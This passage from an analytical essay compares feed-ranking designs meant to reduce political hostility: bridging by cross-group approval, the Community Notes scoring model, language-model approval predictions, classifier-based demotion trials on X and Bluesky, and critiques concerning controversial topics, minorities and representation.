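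The program also excluded notes with fewer than five ratings and raters who had made fewer than ten. After a first run, it dropped raters whose early ratings matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time, and people who had written too many poor notes. This removed about half of the raters and ratings, and the program then ran again on the rest.

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), which ran the core scorer from the open-source code, gives the same two penalties and two thresholds. The scale of the system, however, is very different. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), the core model now covers about three million notes and 1.5 million raters, and X refits it every hour. A rating of "somewhat helpful" now counts as 0.5.

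The penalty also affects notes with few ratings more than the 2022 formula suggests. *Needs More Ratings* calculates that, as the program now scales it, the penalty on the note intercept has the same effect as about nine extra ratings that contribute nothing. The last note in the table would then score 0.55 instead of 0.79. Under the same assumptions, eight unanimous ratings from a balanced group would give 0.38, just short of the 0.40 threshold, and ten would give 0.42. Whether a note reaches the threshold therefore depends partly on how many people have rated it.

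According to the same work, an extra favourable rating can lower a note's score under this model. This can happen when the rater is on the note's own side, because the new rating may lead the program to attribute more of the note's existing support to raters' viewpoint.

#### The note intercept is not a minimum

This model and the minimum rule don't produce the same ranking. Suppose all 200 people in the example rated P and Q as notes, with a like counting as "helpful" and no like as "not helpful". Under the same assumptions as in the table, P would have an intercept of about 0.20 and Q about 0.16, so P would rank first. This is because, when both sides are equally represented, the intercept is close to a plain average of the two sides' ratings minus the overall mean.

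The model does correct for an unbalanced set of raters. If 900 members of A and 100 of B rate P, 64% of the ratings are favourable. The model would attribute most of that surplus to viewpoint and give P nearly the same intercept as before. This removes the majority's advantage but not P's slightly higher average.

For Community Notes this hardly matters, because X publishes only notes above a high threshold. With an overall mean of 0.2, a note needs average approval of about 60% across the two sides. Even a note that everyone in A supports would need approval from at least 20% of B, and neither P nor Q would come close. A feed has no such threshold and must rank all its posts, including many with modest approval, so a platform that borrowed the model would probably need to penalise large factors as well. Konya and colleagues did something similar by favouring statements close to an ideal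 point with a high intercept and a factor of zero.

The method can also score content other than notes. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) applies the same model to ordinary replies that challenge misinformation, using only people's votes for and against them.

#### One scale or several

The core model places everyone along a single dimension. When Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second, the prediction error fell only from 0.076 to 0.073. Goyal and colleagues defend the choice with evidence from the US Congress, where one dimension explains more than 83% of the variation in roll-call votes. They add that a typical rater has scored fewer than 1% of all notes, so extra dimensions may fit noise.

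But Congress is a poor guide to a worldwide platform, and X has far more data than it had in 2022. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) fitted a version with two scales, ordered so that the first captures the largest source of disagreement. The intercept separated published notes from rejected ones and the note's position on the first scale did not, as intended.

### Predicting approval for a new post

A feed has to rank posts that hardly anyone has seen. Suppose five members of B have seen Q, which 34% of B would like. The chance that none of the five likes it is about one in eight, and the minimum rule would then give a good bridging post a score of zero. P, which only 10% of B would like, has about an 8% chance of getting at least two likes from its first five viewers in B, which would make it look more popular there than Q actually is. With thousands of new posts to rank, these errors would be common.

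One remedy is to estimate the missing reactions. People in the peacebuilding project could not vote on every statement, so Konya and colleagues inferred the missing votes from those cast, then calculated agreement for each group from the completed table. A large platform whose models already predict whether a particular viewer will like a post could do something similar by averaging those predictions across a sample of people from each group. This still requires some early reactions, or at least a record of how people responded to similar posts.

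A language model can predict cross-group approval from a post's text alone. Diverse Approval, one of the five rankers tested by Stray and colleagues, used a language model to predict whether average Republicans and average Democrats would both find a post "valuable, interesting, and engaging". This method needs no information about users and works on posts that nobody has seen. But the score is a prediction, and real Republicans and Democrats may react differently.

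*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) compared real people's answers to political surveys with answers simulated by several models from 2024 and early 2025. The simulations were generally less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats. Newer models may do better, but any remaining imbalance matters a great deal under the minimum rule, because the prediction for a single group determines the whole score.

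Language models asked for a rating on a scale also tend to choose values near the middle, according to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026). Suppose a model's estimates were all halfway between the true approval rate and 50%. It would predict 60% and 30% for P, and 44% and 42% for Q. Q would still win on the minimum, but its lead would shrink from 24 to 12 percentage points, so a smaller random error could reverse the order. In that paper's project, each simulated lawmaker wrote a one-sentence verdict on a proposed statement instead of giving a number, and a separate step turned the sentence into a rating.

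A platform could check such predictions against posts that many people from both groups have already rated. It would have to measure accuracy for each group separately, because a model that is accurate on average could still be badly wrong about one group.

### How the methods compare

| Method | With few reactions | With more than two groups | Information about users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum rule with stated groups | Very unstable unless the platform smooths the rates | One group can sink a post | Each person's group |
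| Polis | Estimates start at one half | Allows up to five groups, and each extra group lowers the score | Votes, from which it infers groups |
| Community Notes model | Scores stay near zero until ratings build up | Uses a scale instead of groups, and can miss divides that lie off it | Ratings, from which it infers a viewpoint |
| Language model | Works with none | Can consider any group it is told about, with uneven accuracy | None |

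No method is best in every column. Only the language model can score a new post immediately. Once many people on both sides have rated a post, there is little reason to use simulated ratings instead of theirs. A sensible system might start with a prediction and give it less weight as real reactions arrive, much as Polis does with its starting estimate of one half.

New users cause a problem similar to the one caused by new posts. The Community Notes model places people near the centre of the scale until they have rated enough notes to reveal a viewpoint. Goyal and colleagues point out that the model therefore treats a newcomer with strong opinions as neutral, and attributes their approval to the note's quality when some of it should be attributed to viewpoint.

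Learning from reactions protects privacy somewhat, because nobody has to declare a party. Meta, which runs a similar notes system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, says it considers only each contributor's rating history, according to the copy of its help text in *Facebook Community Notes*. But the program still calculates a position for each rater, which may reveal much the same thing as a declared party. X also publishes its ratings data, so outsiders can calculate the positions themselves, as *Two Fault Lines* did. A company running an ordinary feed could keep the positions private, but it would still hold an estimate of every active user's political outlook.

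### Mixing the score with engagement

A company that earns money from attention is unlikely to rank by cross-group approval alone. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), which deals with ranking posts by the values they express, expects any new signal of this kind to sit alongside engagement, and notes that adding up weighted terms is standard practice in the industry. A simple mixture is:

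score = (1 − w) × overall like rate + w × minimum

The weight w runs from 0, where only total likes count, to 1, where only the lower of the two groups' like rates counts. With 100 people in each group, P has an overall like rate of 0.40, which is 0.04 higher than Q's 0.36, but Q's minimum is 0.24 higher than P's. The two posts tie when (1 − w) × 0.04 = w × 0.24, so Q ranks first when w is above 1/7, or about 0.14.

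In general, the order flips when w equals the lead on likes divided by the sum of the two leads. A small weight is therefore enough to reorder posts that are nearly equal in popularity, but moving a popular divisive post down takes a much larger one. With 900 people in A and 100 in B, P's lead on likes grows to 0.264, and the order flips only at w = 0.52. A weight tested on a balanced population could have far less effect where one group dominates.

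Personalisation further raises the weight needed to rank Q above P for some people. The minimum, the product and the note intercept all give a post the same score for everyone. Wojcik and colleagues remark that this departs from the usual purpose of matrix factorisation, which is to recommend different things to different people. Engagement scores depend on the viewer. A typical member of A has a 70% chance of liking P and a 38% chance of liking Q. If the feed uses those figures instead of the overall like rate, P's lead is 0.32 and the order flips at w = 4/7, or about 0.57. A typical member of B is more likely to like Q and would see it first at any weight. At w = 0.5, members of A would therefore still see P first and members of B would see Q first, as they would with no bridging term.

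These weights make sense only because both parts of the score run from 0 to 1. X's engagement score adds up dozens of predictions with very different weights, so a platform using such a score would have to put both parts on a common scale for a weight like 0.5 to be meaningful.

It also matters when the program applies the new score. If Q comes from an account that few members of A follow, it may never be among the candidate posts that the feed ranks for them, and no value of w can make it appear. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* argues that a signal about values can do more to change what people see if it is introduced earlier in the process. For cross-group approval, that would mean searching for posts like Q, including from accounts the viewer has never come across.

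## The case for scoring what posts say or who writes them

Cross-group approval is only an indirect guide to hostility. A platform could instead target hostility directly, by using a program to detect hostile posts and rank them lower, or by ranking down posts from the kind of account that tends to write them. Supporters of this design point out that it needs no record of users' politics and can score a post before anyone has reacted to it.

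Any program that reads a post's text has some of this advantage. The Diverse Approval ranker, for example, can also score brand-new posts. But a platform has to ask people from both parties to check that ranker's predictions, while it can ask a few trained readers to check whether a post expresses contempt for Republicans.

### Turning a social-science measure into a score

Jia and colleagues (2023) built such a score by rewriting an existing social science measure of attitudes that threaten democracy as instructions for a language model. They then used the model's scores to order a feed. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) applied the method to live feeds on X, in a study that Science published in 2025. They report that the model had matched trained annotators about as well as the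 annotators matched each other. In the earlier lab test, where people saw a fixed set of posts, reordering the feed had also reduced polarisation.

The measure has eight parts: partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence, support for undemocratic candidates, opposition to bipartisanship, social distrust, social distance (not wanting contact with the other side) and biased evaluation of politicised facts. The program first picks out political posts, defined broadly to include social issues and current events. A language model then gives each post a point for every part its text expresses, and the program treats a post with four or more points as hostile.

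A post might read, "Never compromise with those traitors. You can't trust anyone these days, and I wouldn't have one of them in my house." It would probably score four, one point each for animosity, opposition to bipartisanship, distrust and social distance. "Their tax plan is a disgrace" would score one at most and keep its place in the feed.

### Raising and lowering hostility on X

Participants installed an extension for Chrome or Edge. When they opened the "For You" feed, the extension intercepted the posts and sent them to the researchers' server, which returned them in a new order. This added about three seconds to the first load, including for the control groups. The researchers did not need X's cooperation. Because the extension worked only in a browser, they told participants to use X only on the web.

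Piccardi and colleagues ran two experiments in parallel in the summer of 2024, each with its own control group. Nobody's feed changed for the first three days. Over the next seven, the extension changed the treatment groups' feeds. In the first experiment, it moved every hostile post so far down that participants would see it only after a lot of scrolling. In the second, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds, choosing ones that matched the participant's own politics. 1,256 people finished, 727 in the first experiment and 529 in the second. All were Democrats or Republicans, and at least 5% of the posts in their feeds were about politics or social issues.

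Before the feeds changed, hostile posts made up 10.6% of what people saw. The first treatment cut exposure to them by 91%, and the second raised it by 23%. The table compares each treatment group with its control group and gives 95% intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | Hostile posts lowered | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, survey after the experiment (0–100) | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
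| Warmth towards the other party, question in the feed (0–100) | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, question in the feed (0–100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, question in the feed (0–100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |
| Share of posts reposted | 0.46%, control 0.74% | 1.07%, control 0.52% |
| Share of posts liked | 4.15%, control 4.96% | 5.46%, control 4.48% |

The thermometer question asked only about the other party, so the improvement can't come from people liking their own side less. Both intervals for the final survey only just exclude zero. However, two experiments with separate control groups found effects in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, and chance is less likely to explain both results than either one alone. About 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so not many can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers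 wanted. The effects did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

Piccardi and colleagues equate the changes of about two degrees with three years or more of the national trend in partisan animosity. But nobody knows whether the warmth would have lasted or grown, because the treatment ran for only a week and the final survey came the day after it ended. The changes in anger and sadness seem to have been brief, because they appeared in the questions asked in the feed but not in the final survey, which asked about the whole week. Feelings of calm and excitement did not change.

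The size of the effect is also hard to relate to the number of posts. If warmth changed in proportion to the number of hostile posts people saw, a 91% cut should have had about four times the effect of a 23% rise, but the two effects were similar. The added posts all came from the reader's own side, which may have made them more influential, or the estimates may be too rough to show the difference.

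Some of the extra warmth could also have come from seeing less politics of any kind. Political posts made up 32% of the average feed, and about a third of them were hostile. If other posts moved up in their usual proportions, lowering the hostile ones would have cut the political share to about a quarter. A control group that lost the same number of civil political posts would have shown whether this reduction contributed to the warmth.

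People whose feeds had fewer hostile posts reposted 38% less and liked 16% less than their control group. A company would care a great deal about losses of that size. None of the differences in engagement was statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to confirm such losses or rule them out. The figures therefore don't support much confidence in the researchers' conclusion that any effect would be small.

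The study also found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. This suggests that engagement-based ranking would promote hostility mainly by promoting politics. In Milli and colleagues' audit, however, Twitter's feed favoured hostile posts even among political ones, which suggests a stronger effect.

### Reducing the influence of heavy posters on Bluesky

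The method used on X scores each post separately. Brady and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, also consider who wrote it. They cite research showing that a small number of extreme partisans write most of the toxic political posts, so an engagement-based feed misleads readers about what people on a platform are like. Their remedy, "diversified extremity", combines a rule about authors with two scores for text.

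The feed takes the posts an engagement-based feed would pick and reorders the political ones. It lowers posts that a classifier labels toxic and raises those it labels constructive. It also lowers posts by anyone who has posted more than five times in 24 hours, which covers roughly the most active 1% of accounts. The count resets daily. This rule relies on the finding that the heaviest posters tend to be the most extreme, because the feed, despite its name, doesn't measure how extreme anyone's views are.

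Both text scores come from Perspective, a set of classifiers made by Google's Jigsaw unit. (Some of the rankers that Stray and colleagues tested also use Jigsaw's classifiers.) Perspective defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. A constructive comment makes specific or well-reasoned points without disrespect or provocation.

In a pilot in May 2024, the team tried this formula, without the rule about heavy posters:

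score = log(likes) × (0.965 × T + 1.02 × C) / (T + C)

T is the probability that a post is toxic and C the probability that it is constructive. The multiplier on popularity therefore ranges from 0.965 for a purely toxic post to 1.02 for a purely constructive one. This adjustment is small, since a toxic post with about 1,480 likes would tie with a constructive one with 1,000. Even so, toxic posts made up 2.8% of the top 250, down from 4.3% under ranking by likes and close to the 2.9% across Bluesky.

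The original plan also reserved at least a quarter of the political posts for the other side. Brady and colleagues dropped this rule during peer review, arguing that showing people their opponents' posts can backfire and that such a rule works only where the other side posts enough. Bluesky leans heavily to the left. Their argument is about exposure diversity, but cross-group approval has a similar weakness, because a platform with few Republicans will collect few Republican ratings.

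#### The eight-week experiment

Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds, so the researchers controlled the whole ranking. They recruited 2,000 active users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and randomly assigned each to an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or the diversified extremity feed. The experiment ran for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, with a survey every week. Of the 1,834 people who opened their feed at least once, 1,475 took part in enough weeks to be counted. Dropout did not differ significantly between the feeds.

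The table gives the main results, shown separately for before and after the election where the two periods differ. The combined measure in the third row covers posts about social groups, posts in moral terms and emotional posts.

| Outcome | Engagement-based feed compared with chronological | Diversified extremity feed compared with engagement-based |
|---|---|---|
| Moral outrage in the feed | About 37% more before, 79% more after | Less |
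| Toxic posts in the feed | 13% to 17% more | Less |
| Combined measure | 5% more before, 23% more after | 6% to 7% less |
| How acceptable people think others find toxic political posts (100-point scale) | 5.2 points lower before, 4.8 lower after | 3.4 points higher before, 3.1 higher after (not significant) |
| How much people think the parties dislike each other | 3.5 to 4.5 points more, after the election only | No significant difference |
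| Enjoyment of Bluesky | Lower after the election | Higher after the election |

The diversified extremity feed reduced hostile posts, but the chronological feed stayed closer to the mix of posts on Bluesky as a whole. Comparing the chronological feed with the other two is a little unfair, because it drew on the general stream while they drew on popular posts. Comparing the engagement-based and diversified extremity feeds is fairer, since both started from the same kind of post. The toxic share also differed by source within feeds. At its peak, it was 15.8% among posts from accounts people did not follow and 10% among posts from accounts they followed.

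Brady and colleagues expected the engagement-based feed to make toxic posts seem more acceptable, but people with that feed overestimated how much others disapproved of toxic political posts. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) quotes Brady describing the opposite error, but the study's supplement is clear that people overestimated disapproval.

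The diversified extremity feed made these beliefs more accurate by making people think toxic posts were more widely accepted. People with that feed also rated such posts about four points more acceptable than people with the engagement-based feed did. These results are awkward for a feed that is supposed to reduce hostility, and they show that accurate beliefs about other people and better behaviour are separate goals.

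The redesign barely changed how much toxicity people thought there was. Before the election, users with the chronological feed overestimated the toxic share of posts on Bluesky by about 33 percentage points, and users with the diversified extremity feed were no more accurate than those with the engagement-based one. The redesign may have changed the feed too little for anyone to notice.

The results for partisan animosity mostly concern what participants believed about the parties' feelings, not how they felt themselves. The researchers had planned to make participants' own animosity a main outcome but moved it to the exploratory analyses after reviewers warned that about 530 people per feed were too few. One reviewer cited a much larger study, with 17,635 people, that found effects of only 0.03 to 0.06 SD. A nine-question measure of political sectarianism showed small increases that were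 not significant, and views on issues such as abortion and gun control did not detectably change. Because the sample was so small, these results are weak evidence about whether the redesigned feed could reduce affective polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues' experiment provides better evidence, though it was much shorter.

The finding on enjoyment is more encouraging for platforms. After the election, people liked Bluesky more with the diversified extremity feed than with the engagement-based one, although they rated the posts themselves as slightly less enjoyable. Logins did not differ, but that means little because everyone had been told to log in twice a day. The feeds had no clear effect on what people liked, shared or posted, but for most kinds of post the estimates could rule out only very large changes, such as engagement doubling or falling by more than half to two-thirds.

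### Who decides what counts as hostile?

A classifier applies somebody's definition of hostility to every post on a platform, and that definition can be contentious. Many people sincerely oppose bipartisanship, for example, and calling an evaluation of politicised facts biased requires someone to decide what an unbiased one would be. Piccardi and colleagues reply that their eight parts come from published research that treats them as threats to democracy from either party. The four-point requirement also protects a post that only rejects compromise. People can at least inspect a written definition, unlike a divide that a program has learned from millions of likes.

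The classifier can still misapply a good definition. In one example from the supplement to Brady and colleagues' study, Perspective labelled a profane, all-capitals post toxic although it was celebrating a redesign of the 3D graphics program Blender. This mistake would not have affected their feed, which penalised only political posts, but the feed could have penalised an equally profane post thanking a senator.

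#### Justified anger

People who report corruption or abuse are often angry, so a feed that ranks angry posts lower could help the people they accuse. Brady and colleagues answer that their feed targets disrespect and leaves strong moral opinions alone. Their supplement partly supports this, since about 10% of the posts that Perspective labelled constructive also expressed moral outrage. One such post called for an investigation into Florida's use of emergency resources to relocate migrants, and described it as morally disturbing to treat people as logistical problems.

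However, the feed as a whole contained less outrage than the engagement-based one. It also contained slightly fewer constructive posts, although one of its aims was to increase them. This is partly because the engagement-based feed promoted outraged posts, including those that also made a reasoned case. The rule about heavy posters contributed too. Those accounts wrote more toxic posts than others but also scored higher for constructiveness (0.19 against 0.16 on average in the engagement-based and diversified extremity feeds), so limiting them removed some constructive posts along with the toxic ones.

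The eight-part measure has a harder problem. Suppose a post accuses a party of trying to overturn an election and tells readers never to trust its supporters, work with them or befriend them. The post could easily score four, whether or not the accusation is true. A defender could answer that the program only moves the post down, and that a post making the same accusation without the contempt would keep its place. That is a reasonable answer for most posts, but people with a real grievance would have to show more restraint than people without one.

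#### Uneven errors

A classifier may also make more mistakes about some groups than others. One trained mostly on standard English may label friendly slang in another dialect as abuse, and one whose examples of hostility came mostly from one party may miss the other party's insults. Supporters reply that a platform can measure and correct such errors, which is harder with a vague sense that a feed is biased.

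Brady and colleagues' experience supports both sides. To measure what appeared in the feeds, they built a classifier for language about social groups. On a list of single words, it did about as well as an average person. On real posts from the experiment, it agreed with human coders only 62% of the time, in a sample where guessing would give about 50%. The team found this large fault because they checked. They replaced the classifier with a language model, which reached 80%, and reclassified every post. But 80% is an overall figure, and accuracy could still differ between the parties. If it did, a platform that used such a classifier for ranking would put one party at a steady disadvantage. Piccardi and colleagues found similar effects for Democrats and Republicans, but this doesn't remove the worry, because the finding concerns readers and not the people whose posts the program lowered.

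### One post under each design

Suppose a woman who has already posted six times today writes a polite, well-sourced argument for tighter limits on abortion. Among the people who see it, 60% of conservatives and 5% of liberals approve.

| | Scoring the text | Scoring the author | Scoring approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the program needs | The post and a definition of hostility | The account's recent activity | Real or predicted reactions from both groups |
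| Typical mistake | Misreads slang, irony or justified anger | Lowers good posts by busy writers | Lowers civil posts that one side rejects |
| Rank of the abortion post | High | Low | Low |

The post is polite and reasoned, so Perspective would probably label it constructive, and it expresses few if any of the eight antidemocratic attitudes. A rule about heavy posters ranks it lower because it is her seventh of the day, and would do the same to a recipe if the rule applied to all topics. The minimum rule gives it 0.05 because most liberals reject its conclusion, however fairly she puts it. A platform that wants to promote only what both sides can endorse would therefore show the post to very few people, but a platform that wants less contempt in its feeds has no reason to hide it.

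## The case that cross-group approval hides disagreement and minority views

When posts on every subject compete in one list, ranking by cross-group approval favours a recipe over a post about abortion, because neither side has a reason to reject a recipe. Critics see this preference for safe subjects as a serious fault. They also object that the method protects only the groups a platform measures and holds back true claims that one side dislikes.

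### Safe subjects and vague statements

In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics* (2024), Milli, Thorburn and colleagues examined 70 million web links shared on Facebook. They scored a link highly if people who normally disagree with each other valued it, and did not adjust for its topic. The highest-scoring links came from higher-quality websites, but this scoring could also push down links about controversial topics.

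The gain in quality fits earlier experience. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that several platforms have measured how varied an item's audience is, and that people working on them commonly thought items with more varied audiences tended to be better. But the gain and the loss on Facebook may partly share a cause. If low-quality sites write mostly about divisive subjects, a rule that demotes those subjects will also demote those sites, without favoring better articles on any given subject. Comparing source quality within each topic would show how much of the gain remains.

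Ranking by cross-group approval deletes nothing, so "censorship" is a strong word for it. But a feed has room for only a few of its candidate posts, so a post that drops from 40th place to 400th is effectively hidden. Community Notes has a similar tilt against divisive topics. According to *Two Fault Lines*, X publishes 27% of notes written about scams but 7% of those about immigration.

Milli, Thorburn and colleagues suggest that a platform may need to take topics into account if it wants all of them to stay visible. One way is to divide each post's minimum score by the average for its topic. In this invented example, the feed has room for two posts.

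| Post | Minimum score | Topic average | Score divided by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tips for growing tomatoes | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| Photo of a prize marrow | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Doctor explains what a new abortion law changes | 0.18 | 0.12 | 1.50 |
| Argument for repealing the law | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

On the raw minimum, gardening takes both places. After the adjustment, the doctor's explanation comes first and the tomatoes second.

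Somebody then has to define the topics. If "politics" is a single topic, posts about the parks budget will crowd out posts about abortion. Writers could also cheat by adding the word "abortion" to a gardening post, since the marrow post would score 3.75 if the program compared it with abortion posts. The adjustment brings abortion posts back into the feed but doesn't change the order within each topic, so the argument for repeal still comes last, as would an equally partisan argument for keeping the law.

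People also agree more easily when a statement is vague. *Bridging Algorithms as Practical Tools for Depolarisation*, an article from the Catalan peace institute ICIP, compares this to diplomacy, where negotiators who can't agree on how to divide the costs of a settlement sometimes agree to divide them "fairly" and postpone the real argument. The article finds that some of the top-ranked values and visions for the future in the dialogues between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders were very general.

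Yet the same dialogues are also the best counterexample to the critics. They produced five demands to world leaders and the international community, each with more than 90% support on both sides, though few subjects are more divisive. But they took place under conditions that a large social media feed doesn't offer. The participants were peacebuilders who had joined to find common ground, and their statements competed only with others on the same conflict. A feed also lacks the preparation that ICIP observes where bridging has worked best, with organisers putting a lot of effort into good faith beforehand.

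### A minority inside two majorities

Suppose a platform has 1,000 users, 500 in each of two parties. A religious minority makes up 200 of them, 100 in each party. One post reports that landlords are refusing to rent to members of the minority. All 200 approve of it, and so do 10% of the other users. Another post is a joke at the minority's expense. None of the 200 approve of it, but 60% of the other users do.

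In each party, the 100 minority members and 40 of the other 400 people approve of the report, which is 28% of the party. For the joke, 240 of the 400 approve, or 48% of the party.

| What the platform compares | Report on landlords | Joke about the minority | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total approvals | 280 | 480 | Joke |
| Minimum across the two parties | 0.28 | 0.48 | Joke |
| Minimum across the minority and everyone else | 0.10 | 0.00 | Report |

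When the groups are political parties, the minimum rule, which scores a post by its lowest approval in any group, protects this religious minority no better than counting likes does. The joke even counts as a bridging post, because it appeals to a prejudice that Left and Right share. Treating the minority as its own group would reverse the order, but the platform would then have to know people's religion. There are also many minorities, and very few posts would score well if the minimum were taken across dozens of groups.

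Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*. If a platform ranks posts by approval from both Celtics and Knicks fans, the top posts may all be about Kadeem Allen, who played for both basketball teams, even though most fans of either team would rather read about something else.

Community Notes doesn't need to name groups, but its single scale can miss a second divide. *Two Fault Lines* tested for one by hiding some ratings and predicting them. Adding a second scale cut the typical error from 0.309 to 0.290, while a third barely helped. The paper interprets the second scale as trust in institutions, because notes on Covid and Ukraine have the most extreme scores on it. In another test, the model learned raters' positions without any notes on those two subjects, and the second scale still improved its predictions of how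 the same people rated the excluded notes. So people seem to differ consistently in some way that one scale misses, though this test doesn't establish that the difference is trust.

X was also less likely to publish notes that split raters on the second scale. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely split raters on the first scale, X published 71.5% of those that split raters least on the second and 11.7% of those that split them most. Some of the unpublished notes may be worse, since their general helpfulness scores were low whether the model used one scale or two. But a single scale doesn't show that people at one end of the second divide found them helpful. It isn't obvious what a platform should do with that information. It could require approval across both divides, which would be stricter than the present rule, or accept approval across either, which would be more lenient.

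Minority raters may also learn to stop dissenting. *Two Fault Lines* cites an argument by Alimohammadi and colleagues (2026) that moderation by consensus pushes these raters towards the majority's view. The 2022 version of Community Notes gave them a reason to conform, since raters whose ratings differed too often from the provisional results lost their influence.

### Reserving places instead of requiring agreement

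A different goal is to give each sizeable group something it approves of, whether or not anyone else likes it. Revel and colleagues, a team at Meta, borrow a standard for this from the theory of committee elections, called *justified representation*. Suppose a site has n users and room to highlight k comments. A group is *cohesive* if all its members approve of the same comment. In every cohesive group of at least n/k people, at least one member must approve of a highlighted comment. With 300 users and ten highlighted comments, the standard applies to cohesive groups of at least 30 people.

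An example from Revel and colleagues shows how much justified representation can differ from cross-group approval. Twelve people, six on each side, vote on five comments, and the site will highlight three. Comments 1 and 2 are each popular on a different side and have no support on the other. Comments 3, 4 and 5 are supported only by the same two people, one from each side. The minimum rule gives comments 1 and 2 a score of zero and the other three a score of 1/6, so all three places go to comments that only those two people support. Justified representation requires comments 1 and 2 to be included because each has the support of a group of at least four, which is large enough under that rule. That leaves one place for a comment with support on each side.

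The price is the score of the best unrestricted selection divided by the score of the best selection that meets the standard. Here the three minimum scores add up to 1/2 without the standard and 1/6 with it, so the price is 3. Revel and colleagues prove that under the minimum rule the price can be as high as k, the number of places, but no higher, so this is the worst possible result for three places. For a text classifier there is no limit, because its scores need not be related to what users approve of.

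Representing everyone lowers the total score much less when opinion falls into a few camps. If each camp has a comment that all its members approve of, the site can represent everyone with one comment per camp and fill the remaining places by score. With g camps and k places, where g is less than k, ranking by score alone gives a total at most k/(k − g) times as high. For two camps and eight places, that limit is 8/6, or about 1.33.

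The team tested the method on real opinions, using answers to ten questions about campus protests and the right to assemble from two online sessions with about 300 participants each. They selected eight comments per question. Their program repeatedly picked the comment approved by the most people who were not yet represented, until every large enough group had some representation, then filled the remaining places by score. It did not need labels for participants' politics. The table counts people as unrepresented if they approved of none of the eight comments, and its losses are approximate, calculated from averages.

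| How the program scores comments | Unrepresented without the standard | Unrepresented with it | Score given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals ("engagement") | 18% | 5% | About 5% |
| Minimum across left, centre and right | 15% | 4% | About 6% |
| Text classifier for qualities such as curiosity, reasoning and respect | 4% | 2% | About 15% |

Giving up about 5% of approvals seems worthwhile, since it cut the number of people left without any comment they approved of by more than two-thirds. The loss was small because one or two comments were always enough to meet the standard. But "engagement" here means approval votes, and nobody saw the new rankings, so the 5% can't be read as a loss of clicks or viewing time. A model also filled in most of the votes, because each participant judged only a few comments.

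The results are less favourable to bridging without the standard. The minimum rule left out almost as many people as simply counting approvals did, while the classifier, which did not use data on who approved of what, left out far fewer. Revel and colleagues suggest that thoughtful comments may appeal to more kinds of people than comments chosen to bridge three political groups. They also acknowledge that the model used to fill in missing votes may have overestimated approval of longer comments, which the classifier also tends to favour.

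*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compared more methods on data from the same source. On controversial questions, counting approvals represented people no better than choosing comments at random, and sometimes worse. The minimum rule consistently did better than counting approvals but usually did worse than methods designed for representation. The data included only two controversial questions, one with 105 participants, but the findings held up on a second dataset from a virtual citizens' assembly in Britain. Hafid and colleagues call bridging a strong compromise because it also finds the comments with the broadest support, but note that it depends on knowing people's politics.

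#### How much representation?

Justified representation is a weak guarantee. In the earlier example, with 1,000 users and ten places, it protects groups of at least 100 people who all approve of the same post. The 200 members of the minority all approve of the report on landlords, so at most 99 of them can be left with a list that contains nothing they approve of. The rest must approve of something on the list, but it need not be the report. One cat video that every user likes would satisfy the standard for the whole platform. This problem is smaller in a comment section, where everyone is answering the same question, than in a feed that covers everything.

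Justified representation also doesn't guarantee each group a proportional share of the places. Suppose 60 people approve of one set of ten comments and the other 40 approve of a different ten. Choosing the ten comments with the most approvals would select only the majority's. Nine comments from the majority's set and one from the minority's would satisfy justified representation, because all 40 people in the minority approve of that one comment. Most people would probably consider a split of six and four fair. Hafid and colleagues test a stricter standard that comes closer to this split by requiring each chosen comment to represent roughly the same number of people.

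The order of comments also matters, because few people read to the bottom. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) describes *proportional rankings*, in which a group's share of the top places matches its share of the participants, however far down the reader gets. If the 40 people agree on enough ideas to fill their places, they should have about two of the first five comments and four of the first ten. Revel and colleagues say it isn't yet clear how to combine such rankings with a score for quality.

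All these methods assume one list that everyone sees, whereas a feed differs from person to person. Members of the religious minority would probably see the report on landlords anyway, because an engagement-based feed predicts that they will like it. They lack an audience outside the minority. A platform that wanted to apply proportional representation to feeds would have to reserve places for the minority's posts in the feeds of other people, who may not want them. It would also have to decide whether to count approval from every user or only from those who saw the post, which Revel and colleagues leave open.

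### Claims that are true and unwelcome

Suppose a city's police have faked evidence, and whether people believe it depends on their party. A post documenting the fraud wins approval from 80% of one party and 5% of the other. A post falsely denying it gets the reverse. Both score 0.05 under the minimum rule, so an appeal for calm that 40% of each party likes ranks above both. The rule doesn't take into account what the police did. Engagement-based ranking doesn't favour the true post either, but it would probably leave the accusation where people could see and argue about it.

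This example matters especially to supporters of *agonism*, a theory of democracy that values open conflict. Its best-known advocate, the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, argues that politics can't eliminate conflict and that every consensus excludes somebody. In her view, a healthy democracy turns enemies into adversaries, who fight hard for their positions but accept each other's right to do so. Kate Crawford applied this idea to ranking in *Can an Algorithm Be Agonistic?* (2016). She points out that incompatible views coexist on platforms like Facebook and YouTube, yet their algorithms produce clear winners by rules that users can't see or negotiate.

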